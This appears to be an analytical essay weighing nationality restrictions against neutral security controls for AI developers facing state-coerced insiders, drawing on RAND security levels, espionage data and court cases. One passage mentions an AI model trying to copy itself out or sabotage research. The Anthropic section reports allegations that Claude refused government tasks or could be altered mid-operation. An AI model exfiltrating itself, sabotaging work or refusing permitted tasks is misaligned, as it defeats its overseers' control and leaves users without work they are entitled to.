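An employer can make it safer to report an approach from a foreign state by promising in advance that an employee who does so will keep her job and pay. It can provide a lawyer and a contact at the FBI, and help her relatives move if they are free to leave. It can also let her transfer to less sensitive work without telling her colleagues why. These measures remove some of the risks she faces from her employer and the US government, and a few of those she faces from the foreign state.

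An amnesty for small lapses is particularly useful. If an employee can admit to an early favour for an intelligence service without losing her job, the service's threat to reveal it is much weaker. She may still hesitate to come forward, because the company can't promise that prosecutors will be equally lenient.

Structural controls can also help a coerced researcher by giving her a true excuse. She can tell her handler that she can't copy the file without a colleague's approval and that the company logs everything she does. A handler who believes her may give up, but one who doesn't may still punish her family or ask for something she can provide, such as the approvers' names.

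Reports also protect the rest of the staff. Suppose a state looking for two approvers contacts ten people, each of whom has a 5% chance of yielding, and 30% of those who refuse tell the company. The chance of at least one report is about 97%. If only 5% of those who refuse report the contact, perhaps because they expect to be treated with suspicion, the chance falls to 39%. A state that needs several insiders is therefore much more likely to be exposed when employees trust their company, and defenders of neutral measures worry that a nationality rule would damage this trust.

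Employer support has limits because an employer can't lift an exit ban or get a brother out of prison. RAND's strictest level includes personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, but a bodyguard in San Francisco can't protect a parent in Wuhan. If an employer can do nothing about half of all threats, and support cuts yielding by 60% in the other half, the overall rate of yielding falls by 30%. In the running example, expected successes would drop from 0.325 a year to about 0.23. Excluding the 50 nationals would reduce them to 0.175, even if the state redirected its approaches. Without access controls, support and reporting would have to work better than this to match exclusion.

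RAND's third security level includes a programme for reporting security risks, but nobody seems to have published a study of how such programmes affect coerced employees. Such a study would be difficult because people who yielded and kept quiet would be missing from the data. The programmes plausibly help, but any figure for how much is a guess.

### Other kinds of insider

RAND treats bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate who already works for the attacker as separate ways of using people. Requiring a second person's approval to access stored data obstructs all three. It also obstructs hackers who steal an employee's credentials, because those credentials carry only that employee's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues add a less familiar insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. They say the defences against such a model overlap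 substantially with those against states.

Neutral controls protect against thieves with many motives, which is a good reason to build them first. A company that spends $50 million on isolated storage gets this broad protection, whereas a rule against one country's citizens covers one group of potential insiders.

Monitoring behaviour is less versatile than the technical limits. According to US government guidance in the draft standard, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with co-workers often precede some types of insider crime. A coerced employee may show neither sign, so even a company that is good at spotting both could miss one.

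Controls with many uses may still not be enough against coercion by the strongest states. Someone who favours a nationality rule could accept this part of the argument and still want the rule as an additional measure.

### Whether the strictest standards use nationality

If nationality rules were essential against the strongest states, standards written with those states in mind would probably include them. RAND's study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Coerced insiders matter most from SL3 up.

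| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access; approval by several people; interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage; output limits in hardware; delays that allow review; protected logs |
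| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; personal protection |

Although SL3 covers insiders, an employee under pressure from a state doesn't fit neatly into that level. She may have no special skills, but the state's intelligence service does, so protection against her has to match the service's abilities, which means SL4 or SL5.

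None of the measures RAND lists for its five security levels requires citizenship. SL5 comes closest, because it calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented government information, and the US government normally grants clearances for such information only to citizens. A company could copy the government's buildings, networks and procedures without requiring citizenship, but whether that would count as "equivalent" is debatable.

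The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes the threat in more detail, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its proposed measures include a network with no outside connections and, within it, smaller "weight enclaves" whose physical limits on outgoing data should prevent theft even if other defences fail. Staff are placed in five levels according to their access, and those at the higher levels must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, whatever their nationality.

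The standard's controls contain no nationality rule, although the criteria for judging individuals are in a separate document. The accompanying government guidance on outside developers lists citizenship as one of several possible screening criteria. Under the standard itself, companies are to place those developers in the same five levels as employees.

The contact screening in US arms-export rules is a precedent for judging people by their contacts and conduct. Just Security explains that, under the provision behind this screening, nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence articles, including technical data. The precedent is useful because it concerns sensitive military technology, but it is weaker for Chinese nationals, whose nationality is the one most in dispute, because the same rules include a policy of denying licences for them.

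The two sets of standards are decent evidence that security specialists can design protection against top-tier states mainly around access, but weaker evidence that such protection would be enough. RAND's experts disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that even SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting is adequate or whether companies need government involvement. A June 2026 presidential memorandum could provide some of that involvement. Just Security reports that the forms of assistance it lists for AI companies include help with vetting staff. Government help need not involve a nationality rule, but if companies need that help, their own neutral measures are not enough.

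### How far AI developers have got

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI investigators had found minimal security measures at AI laboratories and had heard of people running experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision.

The evidence from 2026 suggests progress from a low base. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out levels of security for protecting methods, and think most frontier developers might already have the measures in the lowest two. They think developers could probably begin on the third, which adds a programme against insider threats, without major changes to how they work. Lohn, in his April testimony, still described American AI developers as having little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. He also criticised the state laws in California and New York for requiring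 only "abstract cyber defenses".

Work on SL5, the highest security level, is mostly preparation. The group behind the SL5 standard wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. MATS, a research training programme, says the group is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national programme to complete this work and says it should address personnel security, among other needs.

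Some of the missing protections are in hardware, and designing better chips takes years. Thiergart and colleagues say that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. A coerced insider could exploit this, because each step would look legitimate.

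Neutral measures could therefore be enough for weights, but only once a company has built those measures. In the meantime, the company can cut the number of people with access, remove stray copies or require a second approval before it reaches SL5. If these early steps halved the success rate in the running example from 0.5 to 0.25, expected successes would be about 0.16 a year. That is slightly fewer than under exclusion if the state redirects its approaches, but about twice as many if it gives them up. It is uncertain whether early measures could halve a top state's success rate, because RAND designed SL3 for weaker attackers.

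### How much a nationality rule would add

In the running example, controls on weights cut the success rate to 0.05, and adding exclusion prevented only 0.015 to 0.025 successes a year. For methods that researchers remember, controls might cut the rate only to 0.4, and exclusion would then prevent 0.12 to 0.20 successes a year, eight times as many. The conclusion that a nationality rule adds little is therefore much weaker for the secrets that controls protect least.

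Defenders of neutral measures can reasonably reply that a nationality rule at one company would do little to protect a method that researchers at three other companies also know. An industry-wide rule would deal with that problem, but it would exclude many more people and, like most nationality rules, would not cover naturalised citizens. The reply is weaker for methods that only a few people at one company know. Without a nationality rule, the company would rely on support, reporting and each researcher's discretion, and the state might need only one of them to talk.

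## The case that some nationality restrictions remain necessary

Access controls do little for methods that researchers carry in memory, and an employer can't get an engineer's brother out of a foreign prison. People who want nationality restrictions start from these two gaps. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some states hold legal and physical power over their nationals and their nationals' families that no employer can offset.
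2. Vetting can't detect the pressure, because the evidence is in the coercing state's hands and pressure can begin after hiring.
3. Controls at AI developers are incomplete, and some roles can't be confined.
4. A single loss may be irreversible.
5. The most sensitive roles should therefore exclude certain nationals or admit them only under a special licence.

All four premises contain a good deal of truth. The conclusion is harder to reach, because states exert the strongest pressure through a researcher's relatives, and a researcher who changes nationality still has the same relatives.

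### What Chinese law asks of citizens

Advocates often begin with China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017 and amended in 2018. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help when carrying out their work lawfully.

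On the broad reading of China's National Intelligence Law, every Chinese citizen has to spy when asked, wherever they live. The wording gives this some support, since Article 7 has no exception for citizens abroad and Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to work outside China. A Chinese citizen at a laboratory in San Francisco would have a legal duty to help if an intelligence officer asked.

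Some specialists think this reads too much into China's National Intelligence Law. Requests have to be lawful, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. The law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, but has no separate penalty for declining a request. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that foreign commentators had exaggerated its significance. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun went further in a 2018 declaration to American regulators, disputing that the law applied to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. The declaration was part of Huawei's defence, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

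Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied to Zhong Lun in 2019 that the law's wording matters little, because Chinese law doesn't effectively restrain the state when it wants a company's help. Nor does it when the state wants a researcher's help. If China repealed Article 7, the police could still pressure a researcher by visiting their father. The threats in Operation Fox Hunt didn't depend on a duty to assist intelligence work either.

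The statute probably has some effect of its own. It gives an intelligence officer a respectable way to approach a citizen, and makes it harder for the citizen to insist that refusing is lawful. But a legal duty on citizens is a reason to restrict only citizens, while threats against relatives are a reason to scrutinise anyone whose relatives the state can reach. Under China's nationality law, a Chinese national who settles abroad and takes another nationality loses Chinese citizenship. A Chinese-born researcher who has become an American therefore owes nothing under Article 7, but the state can still threaten her parents in Wuhan.

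In January 2026, eleven Republican senators wrote to the Energy Department to argue for excluding Chinese nationals from the national labs. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reported that they relied on China's security laws, but the full letter, in Senator Tom Cotton's office's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), mentions no Chinese law. The senators reasonably claimed that scientists who don't work for the Chinese government "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they have learned. They also described Chinese nationals as people "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but gave no evidence for this stronger claim.

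### How much citizenship adds to the pressure

Advocates can fairly respond to the point about naturalised citizens' relatives that a state has more ways to put pressure on its own nationals. It can refuse to renew a passport, treat help for a foreign company as disloyalty and prosecute a citizen who comes home, with no foreign embassy entitled to intervene. A rule that covers the people under the most pressure may be worth having even if it misses others.

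It is uncertain how much these additional holds matter, and a difference in how often nationals and others yield doesn't show that. In the running example of a company with 200 researchers, 25% of the coercing state's nationals yielded when approached, compared with 10% of the others. Family ties alone could explain this gap. Suppose researchers with a parent or sibling in the coercing state yield 29% of the time and those without one yield 8% of the time, whatever their citizenship. Because 40 of the 50 nationals have such a relative and only 15 of the other 150 do, the averages come out at about 25% and 10%. A nationality bar would then work only as a rough way of finding people with relatives at risk.

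The premise supports the advocates' case most strongly where access controls are weak, because an employer with strong controls can still limit what a frightened employee can reach.

### What vetting can and can't detect

The senators said vetting is not a sufficient safeguard because the Energy Department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the number of people, China hides affiliations with the Communist Party, and people with no affiliation can still be compelled.

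Having too many people to review individually is mostly a problem for the national laboratories. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received approval to access the laboratories' sites, information or technology. If a careful review took 40 hours, reviewing all of them would occupy about 70 full-time reviewers for a year. An AI developer with 50 such nationals in sensitive roles would need about one reviewer.

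Hidden affiliations make it harder to catch agents sent by a state, but they have little to do with coercion, since the victim may have no affiliation to hide.

The point about compulsion is much stronger, because even a perfect check at hiring can't detect coercion that begins later. If an employer investigates a new researcher thoroughly in January, the police can still visit his mother in June, and only the family and the police would know. In the running example, the state approaches 4% of its nationals at the company each year, so about 15% of those who stay for four years would be approached in that time.

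However, exposure-based screening only has to detect the means of pressuring a researcher, not the pressure itself. A mother's address is a reasonable guide to those means, whether or not the police have already visited her. The employer can ask again each year in case a parent has moved back or the researcher has married.

Advocates can reply that the answers about family come from the researcher. An American company can't check a Chinese household register, and someone who fears losing a job may leave out a brother. Citizenship is easier to verify because it appears on a passport. This is probably the best practical argument for using nationality.

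In the example company, a screen would find all 55 people with a parent or sibling in the coercing state if everyone answered honestly, while a bar on nationals would remove only 40 of them. The bar would catch more of them than the screen only if more than 27% of the 55 concealed their relatives.

The company could also combine the bar with the screen. If 10% concealed their relatives, this would catch about four more exposed people than the screen alone, but it would also exclude ten who weren't exposed. Fewer people would probably conceal their relatives if disclosing them led to help from a security contact rather than removal from the project.

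### Roles that controls can't confine

Even a developer at the highest security level would need some people who understand a whole training method and others who administer the systems that enforce the limits. Advocates of nationality restrictions are right that a company can't divide these jobs into harmless parts.

The alleged bugging of a conference room at OpenAI illustrates another gap. A hidden microphone bypasses file permissions because it records whatever senior colleagues say. According to a Washington Post account that Infobae carried in Spanish, the Saudi engineer whom the FBI arrested held a mid-level job. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably planted the device on 28 September, and a security sweep found it two days later. Access controls would not have prevented the recording, but the sweep, which is also a nationality-neutral measure, may have limited it to two days.

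Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted alone or for a state. Still, the case shows how much the effect of a nationality rule depends on its wording. He had a green card, so a licence requirement for foreign persons would not have covered him. A rule that admitted only US citizens would have kept him out, at least until he naturalised, and he had already lived in the United States for more than a decade.

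The gap in controls justifies restricting only people who know complete methods or run critical systems, which might mean a few dozen jobs at a developer. It doesn't justify excluding an engineer who works on the billing system. It is also a reason to give the restriction an expiry date, since companies may be able to confine some jobs in 2029 that they can't confine in 2026. A role would remain restricted if the main thing to protect is knowledge in someone's head.

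### When a loss can't be undone

A company can't recall a stolen copy of its model weights the way it can change a stolen password. Advocates of nationality restrictions infer that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning allows too much risk, because twenty years without a theft don't make up for one theft. If they are right, the relevant figure is the chance that a state ever succeeds while the secret is still valuable.

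The figures below convert the running example's expected successes per year into the chance of at least one success in ten years, to show how this affects the comparison. An insider's success rate is assumed to be 0.05 for weights, because good controls reduce it, and 0.4 for remembered methods, which are much less protected.

| Secret and policy | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
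|---|---|---|
| Weights, everyone employed | 0.0325 | 28% |
| Weights, nationals excluded, state redirects its approaches | 0.0175 | 16% |
| Weights, nationals excluded, state gives up those approaches | 0.0075 | 7% |
| Methods, everyone employed | 0.26 | 93% |
| Methods, nationals excluded, state redirects its approaches | 0.14 | 75% |
| Methods, nationals excluded, state gives up those approaches | 0.06 | 45% |

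A company that already had good controls would still face a 28% chance of a catastrophic loss of model weights in a decade, and excluding people by nationality would reduce that chance to between 7% and 16%. This is the best case advocates can make for using exclusion to protect weights. Someone who thinks one theft could shift the balance between great powers could sensibly accept large drawbacks for a reduction of that size.

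For methods, exclusion prevents more losses each year, but a loss within ten years remains likely or nearly so. The company mostly gains time. The average wait for the state's first success rises from about four years to seven if the state redirects its approaches, and to about 17 if it doesn't. Since methods go out of date, a delay of a few years may be worth a lot.

Irreversibility also makes every other way of losing the weights matter more. Suppose the same state's hackers would steal the weights about once in ten years, whoever the company employs. The chance of losing the weights to hackers or an insider within a decade is then 73% without a nationality rule. With the rule, it is 69% if the state redirects its efforts and 66% if it doesn't. A copy stolen by a hacker is just as irretrievable as one taken by an insider, so irreversibility strongly supports a nationality rule only when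 the company has already dealt with larger risks.

### What advocates have asked for

The proposals differ considerably in whom they cover and where. Only one on this list is already law. Section 3112 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year bars citizens of four countries from the laboratories and plants that design and make nuclear weapons, unless the government grants a waiver.

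| Proposal | People covered | Places covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3112, in force | Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Nuclear weapons laboratories and plants | Waiver |
| Senate GATE Act, in committee | Scientists from those countries and Cuba | All Energy Department national laboratories | Waiver |
| Senators' letter of January 2026 | Chinese nationals | All Energy Department national laboratories | None mentioned |
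| Luckey and Maguire, October 2026 | Everyone except US citizens | Hiring in the technology industry | A call for a change of focus, with no detailed rule |

The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act would let the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies grant waivers, according to Capitol Releases. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, says that Lee and Cotton introduced the bill in March 2025 and that Democrats are blocking it in committee. A House bill with the same name, H.R. 10092, followed on 13 August 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop the national laboratories from "admitting certain foreign nationals". The American Institute of Physics's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the House bill beyond its introduction.

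A waiver is in effect a licence, and if vetting can't detect coercion, officials who decide on waivers can't detect it either. Advocates could answer that intelligence agencies know more than employers do, and that it is safer to bar people by default and admit them as exceptions. Both points have some force, but they also support government help with individual screening. An advocate of a bar on nationals has to believe that individual decisions would be wrong too often even with that help.

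The rule for the weapons laboratories fits the premises best, since it protects a small number of places with secrets whose loss nobody could reverse. The senators' demand is much broader and would apply to any laboratory site, including those that do unclassified science. In a further letter in June 2026, Cotton and Lee asked whether the department intended to cap Chinese nationals' participation in unclassified research, and which counterintelligence assessments it had made of the concentration of Chinese nationals in particular laboratories and programmes. Such assessments, if they exist, would be much better evidence than the figure of 3,200 approvals, which measures access rather than theft.

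None of these bills would apply to the private AI developers that Gladstone AI's 2025 report warned about. The day after the OpenAI arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued on X that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Their rule is easy to apply and would cover a Saudi suspect as well as a Chinese one. But it would also exclude Canadians and Britons, even though no hostile government has comparable power over their families, and it would admit naturalised Americans whose parents live in Beijing. The rule is therefore poorly targeted as a response to coercion, and makes more sense as a response to divided loyalties or as a view about who should have the jobs.

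Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council under President Biden, gave Luckey and Maguire's side some indirect support when he told the Washington Post that AI is too powerful for countries other than the United States and China to ignore, and that theft is the fastest and cheapest way to advance. If he is right, a list of four or five hostile states will soon look too short. But the argument for restrictions began with the exceptional power a few states have over their people, and that reason becomes weaker as more states are added to the list.

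### The Pentagon and Anthropic's foreign staff

The US government has used foreign staff as a reason to distrust an AI developer at least once, in Emil Michael's court papers of March 2026 about Anthropic. The dispute was over the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", and he formally did so on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the whole rationale for the designation came from a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. By the court's account, the memorandum was about Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and the possibility that it might disable or alter Claude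 during a military operation. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Michael's complaint about staff reached the court after the designation, through his declarations of 17 and 24 March, which the government later added to its record of the decision.

Other developers have similar staff. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI estimated that a significant number of its employees were not US citizens, and said that they included Chinese citizens. OpenAI nevertheless announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. If employing Chinese citizens had been unacceptable in itself, OpenAI would have had the same problem. By the time of the court's decision, the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government relied on was "trust", and it based its distrust largely on the company's public criticism.

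This does little to support the argument that some nationality restrictions remain necessary. If the department can accept foreign staff at a company whose leaders it trusts, it seems to believe that good management can contain the risk, which is much the same as what defenders of neutral measures say.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, and that the designation was arbitrary and outside the statute. Her order doesn't discuss foreign staff, so she neither accepted nor rejected that ground, but two of her findings bear on it. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the department tests each new model before use. A coerced employee would therefore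 have to plant a flaw before delivery that the tests would miss. That is possible, but the government introduced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Lin also noted that the Pentagon's own security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance is some evidence that the company's security was acceptable, though it doesn't mean that anyone has examined every researcher's family.

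The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A foreign service working through a coerced engineer would fit that definition much better than a contract dispute does. But the defence secretary must also find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and Lin found no sign that the department had seriously considered any. To reduce a risk from staff, the department could ask the company to limit who works on government models, or to have a second person review their changes. Advocates of exclusion at AI developers should likewise explain why a narrower measure would fail.

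The government did better in a parallel case. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view, mainly because Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader statute, which covers manipulation by "any person" and, on the majority's reading, requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In the published accounts, neither side's reasoning depends on foreign staff.

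The litigation is unfinished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported in October that Lin had since made the injunction permanent and that nothing further had happened in her court.

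A developer that wants Pentagon contracts still can't tell from these rulings whether Chinese staff would count against it. Congress may ask for better information first. In September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require AI companies doing business with the Pentagon to tell officials how they vet their staff.

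## Does nationality predict who is compromised?

A compromised employee here is one who secretly passes an employer's secrets to a foreign state, whatever the motive. The running example assumed that the coercing state approaches its own nationals four times as often as other staff, and that those nationals give in more often. The real evidence is mainly two lists of people caught spying in the United States and a few criminal cases at technology companies. People with foreign backgrounds make up a large share of known spies, but neither list isolates the effect of citizenship or reveals much about coercion.

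### Americans who spied

PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security, has collected data on American spies for 30 years. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Katherine Herbig (2017) used the data to compare 209 people by when they began spying. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. Others defected, died or pleaded guilty to something less serious, but left clear evidence of what they had done. Researchers coded the cases mainly from public sources such as press reports and books.

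| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Had foreign relatives | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Coercion among their motives | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Coercion the only or main motive | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Of the people who began spying since 1990, 34% were naturalised citizens and 46% had foreign relatives. These shares suggest a higher risk only if they exceed the shares among people who had the same access and didn't spy. An agency that hires immigrants for their languages will have more naturalised spies than one that doesn't, even if immigrants are no more likely to spy than anyone else. Herbig also thinks the rise in divided loyalties comes partly from counting more kinds of offence, such as breaking export controls.

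The PERSEREC data can't be used to test a bar on foreigners, because everyone in it is an American citizen. For example, Herbig leaves out Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national with US permanent residence who worked as a courier for one of the spies in the study. All 209 people in the data would have passed a citizens-only rule, and 44 of the most recent 67 were born in the United States.

Coercion was a motive for only 11 of the 209, and only four of those 11 began after 1979. Herbig attributes the decline to two changes. After the Iron Curtain fell, communist services could no longer threaten people trapped in Eastern Europe to put pressure on their relatives in the West. Changes in American law and attitudes also made blackmail over homosexuality less effective.

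Defenders of neutral measures could argue from the low count that states get American secrets mostly through money and loyalty. But Herbig's first reason suggests that coercion could become more common again if another state had the same hold over people's relatives. China's power to stop people from leaving gives it something like the hold the Soviet bloc lost.

The count is uncertain because researchers judged motives from the public record, and Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. A spy may claim coercion in the hope of a lighter sentence, or hide it to protect family members the handler could reach.

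Most of the 67 recent spies also volunteered. Only 40% were recruited, and intelligence services recruited 60% of those, or about 16 people. A state that coerces someone has to approach them first, so most of these cases are poor evidence of how coercion works.

### Spies by country of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, including 184 born in China, the largest foreign group. A foreign-born person's chance of committing such a crime and being identified was about 1 in 2.2 million a year, roughly six times the chance for someone born in the United States (1 in 13.1 million).

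This is probably the best single figure for the view that foreign origin predicts espionage, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers than it seems. More than half of the 1,485 had broken the Arms Export Control Act. Many of the 172 born in Mexico were in this group, and they mostly sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals, which is hardly evidence about machine-learning engineers. Companies were the victims in only 16% of cases, or about 240 in 30 years.

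Nowrasteh also sorts people by birthplace rather than citizenship, so his foreign-born group includes naturalised Americans. The group also includes 41 people born in Taiwan, whom a bar on Chinese citizens would probably not cover.

The annual rates can't be used to estimate the risk at one company. For 200 foreign-born researchers, they would imply one identified spy every 11,000 years. But the rates cover the general population, which includes children, retirees and millions of others with no access to valuable secrets, while AI researchers are among the people a foreign service most wants to reach. The sixfold ratio might hold at a laboratory, but it could also be smaller there, because part of it may exist because immigrants hold more of the jobs that involve trade secrets. They would then account for more of the thefts even if they were just as honest as their colleagues.

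Nowrasteh concluded that spying by foreign-born people didn't justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, although it did justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law. His calculation covers admission to the whole country. A rule for a few dozen jobs at an AI developer would affect far fewer people, so it could pass a cost-benefit test that a national ban fails.

### Whom investigators look for

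In a post for the Cato Institute, Nowrasteh wrote that he had tried to find every espionage conviction in the period he studied and had "undoubtedly missed a few". Those missing convictions matter much less than the spies who were never caught, since they may differ from the spies in the data.

Investigators find more spies where they look harder, and they have looked hard at China for years. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, an empirical analysis of Economic Espionage Act cases, quotes Christopher Wray as saying in February 2018 that almost every FBI field office saw China using professors, scientists and students. The Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, later that year. Nowrasteh complained that the department had offered plenty of anecdotes about Chinese spies but little or no verifiable data to compare them with spies from other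 countries.

One discovery also tends to lead to another in the same network. Herbig describes how FBI agents secretly searched the home of Chi Mak, an engineer in California who was spying for China, and found Tai-Shen Kuo's name in his address books. Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan, was collecting secrets from US defence officials for a contact in China. When the agents arrested Kuo, he was visiting one of those officials, James Fondren, so they investigated Fondren too. The agents had good reason to follow each lead, but a search that moves from one Chinese contact to the next will produce a cluster of cases involving China, no matter how many undetected spies are working for other countries.

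Unequal attention from investigators could by itself produce a sixfold difference in conviction rates. Imagine an industry with 100,000 employees, 20,000 of them nationals of one state, in which 0.1% of each group is compromised. That makes 20 compromised nationals and 80 compromised others. If investigators catch 60% of the compromised nationals but only 10% of the others, the courts will convict 12 nationals and eight other people. The conviction rate will be six times higher among the nationals, although they were no more likely to be compromised.

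Hidden coercion would distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose 60 of the 20,000 nationals are compromised, 40 of them through threats to their families, and 40 of the other 80,000 employees are compromised, none through threats. Investigators catch half of the willing spies but none of the coerced ones, who are too frightened to talk. They will convict 10 nationals and 20 others, so the nationals' rate will look only twice as high as the others' when it is really six times as high.

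An employer can't tell from conviction data which of these situations is closer to the truth. If prosecutors charge people from one group on weaker evidence, a larger share of that group's cases should end in acquittals or dropped charges. Checking for this bias requires a list of everyone charged, but Nowrasteh's list includes only convictions. Even a list of charges would leave out people who gave in to a threat and never came under suspicion.

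### If the difference is real

Suppose, as an illustration, that an employer somehow knows the true figures. It has 10,000 staff, of whom ten are compromised.

| | Staff | Compromised | Rate | Not compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationals of one state | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 1,994 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 7,996 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9,990 |

The nationals are six times as likely to be compromised as their colleagues. Barring them would remove six of the ten compromised employees and leave the other four in place. It would also exclude 1,994 people who had done nothing wrong, or about 332 for each compromised person removed.

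Supporters of the bar will point out that 20% of the staff account for 60% of the risk. They can also apply the bar only to the most sensitive jobs, so that it excludes fewer people. Suppose there are 100 such jobs, and nationals of this state hold 20 of them. If the risk is the same in these jobs as elsewhere, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 people is compromised. Replacing the 20 with other staff would reduce it to about 5%, as long as the state didn't turn to the replacements. If the loss of the secret would be irreversible, halving the risk may seem to justify removing 20 people from their jobs.

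A supporter of neutral measures will say that 99.7% of the excluded people were innocent and that the four compromised employees who remain can still do serious damage. The company therefore needs controls on everyone anyway, and those controls would also limit what the other six could take if they stayed. If the state recruits six more people from the remaining staff, the company will have lost 2,000 employees and still have ten compromised ones.

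Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how much harm a theft would do, how much the excluded people would contribute and how easily the state can find replacements. The sixfold ratio doesn't measure any of these. Almost any test would give many false alarms when compromised people are so rare. Even a test that found all ten compromised people and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about ten innocent people for each compromised one. Nationality is a much worse test. It may be a reasonable way to decide who gets advice about threats to relatives, but it is poor evidence that a particular person is a spy.

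### Google and Twitter

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from confidential files about Google's AI computing systems into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was building a company in China at the time. While he was there, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so he would seem to be at work.

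Prosecutors didn't claim that anyone had coerced him. They said he wanted to succeed in business and hoped for support from a Chinese government talent programme. The case is good evidence that a Chinese engineer at a leading AI developer stole secrets with China's benefit in mind, but it isn't evidence about threats.

The Twitter case was about the Saudi government's critics, not technology. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of also helping the officials, but he left the United States before he could face charges, and no court has tested the accusation. Abouammo was an American citizen, and Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen.

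Prosecutors didn't allege that either man was coerced, and they said Saudi officials had paid Abouammo. The men's work could still have helped the Saudi government coerce other people, since a state that learns a critic's name can find the critic's family.

### The recordings at OpenAI

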